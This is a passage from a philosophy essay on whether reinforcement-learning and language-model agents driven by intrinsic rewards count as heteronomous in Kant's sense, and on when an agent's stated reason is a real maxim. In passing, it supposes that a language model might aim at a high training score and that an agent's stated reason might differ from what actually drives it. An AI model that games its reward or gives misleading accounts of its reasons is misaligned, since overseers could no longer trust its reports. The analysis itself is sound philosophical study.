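The agent's reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust a policy, and this doesn't require anyone to feel anything. The reward therefore need not be pleasure in Kant's sense, since he says that pleasure and pain are feelings, which express only an object's relation to the subject and tell us nothing about the object (6:211–212). We are most tempted to call the agent heteronomous if we think of its reward as a kind of pleasure, because it would then explore for the pleasure of novelty, as the student reads for the pleasure of learning.

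Perhaps some machines feel pleasure, but we cannot tell pleasure from pain by the sign of a reward. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with the boxes, the best reward function gave a hungry agent either −0.01 or −0.05 at each step. Adding 1 to every reward would have made these 0.99 and 0.95. Over a fixed number of steps, this would have raised the total for every course of behavior by the same amount, so the best one would have remained the best. If negative rewards were pains and positive ones were pleasures, the change would have turned a painful life into a pleasant one without giving the agent any reason to behave differently.

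This does not by itself show that the agent isn't heteronomous. Kant's charge against the student required only that she adopt her principle because of an object that a rational being could fail to want, so it holds without assuming hedonism. An agent might similarly be directed towards novelty without enjoying it, so we also have to ask whether the reward, or whatever earns it, is an object *for the policy*.

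In most systems that use intrinsic rewards, the agent is not trying to get the reward, since a trained agent goes on exploring exactly as before if an engineer deletes its reward function. The reward only explains how the agent came to behave as it does. By contrast, a student who reads only for enjoyment would have no reason to read on if her enjoyment stopped for good.

In this respect the reward is more like an upbringing than a desire. A boy whose parents praised him whenever he said "thank you" may grow into a man who says it without thinking of praise. Kant's table of heteronomous principles includes education, but a person's education can be his reason for acting or only a cause of his habits. If the man says "thank you" *because* his parents taught him to, he is treating his upbringing as his reason. But his upbringing might only have caused the habit, which is how training shapes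 a policy. Such a cause does not make anyone heteronomous, and the second student's sense of duty has causes of this kind too.

Some agents do represent what they pursue. A maze-exploring policy might develop an internal signal for unexplored places and use it to choose where to go. A language model that has learned about its own training from text might aim at a high score. Oudeyer's robot is a clearer case, because it estimates how much learning progress each action would bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. If its progress on an activity stops, it moves to another. In this it resembles the man at KpV 5:23 who cares only how much pleasure he can expect.

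Unlike the robot, this man has made it his policy to go by the amount of pleasure, and he could ask whether that is a good way to live. The robot compares estimates, but it does not represent picking the highest as a rule it might keep or give up. Its occasional random actions depart from that rule without any decision to reject it.

### When a stated reason is a maxim

A language-model agent can put its rule into words. Suppose one with an hour to practise chooses geometry over debugging and writes, "My success rate in geometry is rising, so I will learn more there." That sentence looks much like the student's maxim. It has an action, a circumstance and a purpose, and Kant's interpreters usually state maxims in that form.

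Hooker and Kim think an autonomous machine's network must produce reasons along with actions, and the machine must test whether those reasons would still justify the action if everyone who had them acted on them. They say it does not need feelings or intellectual curiosity. So on their view, a machine could be autonomous without any of the drives that engineers call intrinsic motivation.

The reason an agent writes down may not be the one it acts on. We could test this by changing only the success rates we show the agent. If it chooses geometry even when its progress there has stopped, its stated reason, that it would learn more, was at best a plausible story.

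The stated reason must also be general enough. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance whose designer writes a separate instruction for each route and time of day, telling it to use its siren for non-emergency patients whenever that would be faster. Each instruction applies so rarely that it would do little harm if everyone followed it. But the real reason for all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren merely to save time, drivers would stop making way. Similarly, the agent's real principle might be to practise whatever its designers seem to prefer, and geometry and rising success rates would be just one instance of it.

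Even if the agent passes both tests, so that its stated reason is general and correctly predicts its choices, the statement could still be only a report of what it does. A man with hay fever may correctly say, "I sneeze whenever the pollen count is high", but this is not one of his maxims.

When behavior departs from a maxim, the behavior needs correcting, whereas a report should be corrected to match the behavior. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Suppose the agent stops making progress in geometry but continues to practise it. If its sentence was a report, the agent should revise the sentence, but if it was a maxim, the agent has failed to do what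 it set out to do and should switch to debugging.

An engineer could build an agent that checks its work against a written plan and corrects any departures from it. Following a plan in this way would be much closer to having a maxim than steering by a reward estimate is. But a satellite navigation system also corrects for departures from a planned route, and it has not adopted the route as its principle. For Kant, a maxim is a rule that the subject makes for itself, so the agent must also treat the rule as one it can adopt or reject.

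Suppose someone asks the agent why its own progress should decide what it does when a user urgently needs help with a task it has already mastered. It might give a good answer and return to geometry. Or it might conclude that progress is not a good enough reason in such a case, give up the rule, help the user, and apply that conclusion next time. If its reasoning about the rule regularly controls whether it keeps the rule, we have grounds for calling the rule its maxim. One good answer would not be enough, since the agent could have learned from human writing what people say when they reconsider.

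The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant's moral philosophy, drawing on work from 2025, sets a higher standard for artificial moral persons. Such an agent must see itself as able to transcend its instructions and models, and as bound by universal standards that it imposes on itself. The entry argues that AI is far from meeting this standard. It adds that Kant's arguments mainly concern how we must each regard ourselves. We judge other people largely by analogy with ourselves, and the analogy is weaker for a machine that may be imitating us or may have no conception of itself.

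This standard for having a maxim is too high if a being can act on principles without recognising a moral law. Kant considers that possibility in a note to the *Religion* (6:26). He writes that the most rational being in the world might still need incentives from objects of desire to determine his choice. Such a being might reason very carefully about how to get the most of what he wanted, yet never suspect that there is a law that commands absolutely.

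A language-model agent might likewise adopt learning progress as its principle, hold itself to it, and revise it whenever another policy seemed likely to teach it more. An agent that could do all this would be heteronomous by the definition at G 4:441, because it would look for its law in an object. Even if ten thousand identical copies agreed on the principle, their agreement would not make it a practical law. But the agent would differ in one respect from the student, who can ask whether her policy of reading on is fit to be a law and act on the answer. If the agent lacked this ability, its heteronomy would not be a failure to use it.

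A merely prudent machine, which can reason about its desires but never recognise a moral law, may not count as heteronomous on Kant's view. At G 4:448 he says that every rational being with a will must act under the idea of freedom, and he holds that a free will is a will under moral laws. A machine that could never recognise a moral law would then have no will, so it could not be heteronomous. Kant's note in the *Religion* suggests that practical reasoning about one's desires can exist without moral reasoning, whereas his argument in the *Groundwork* implies that any being with a will is subject to the moral law. Whether the machine could be heteronomous depends on which of these claims Kant should have given up.
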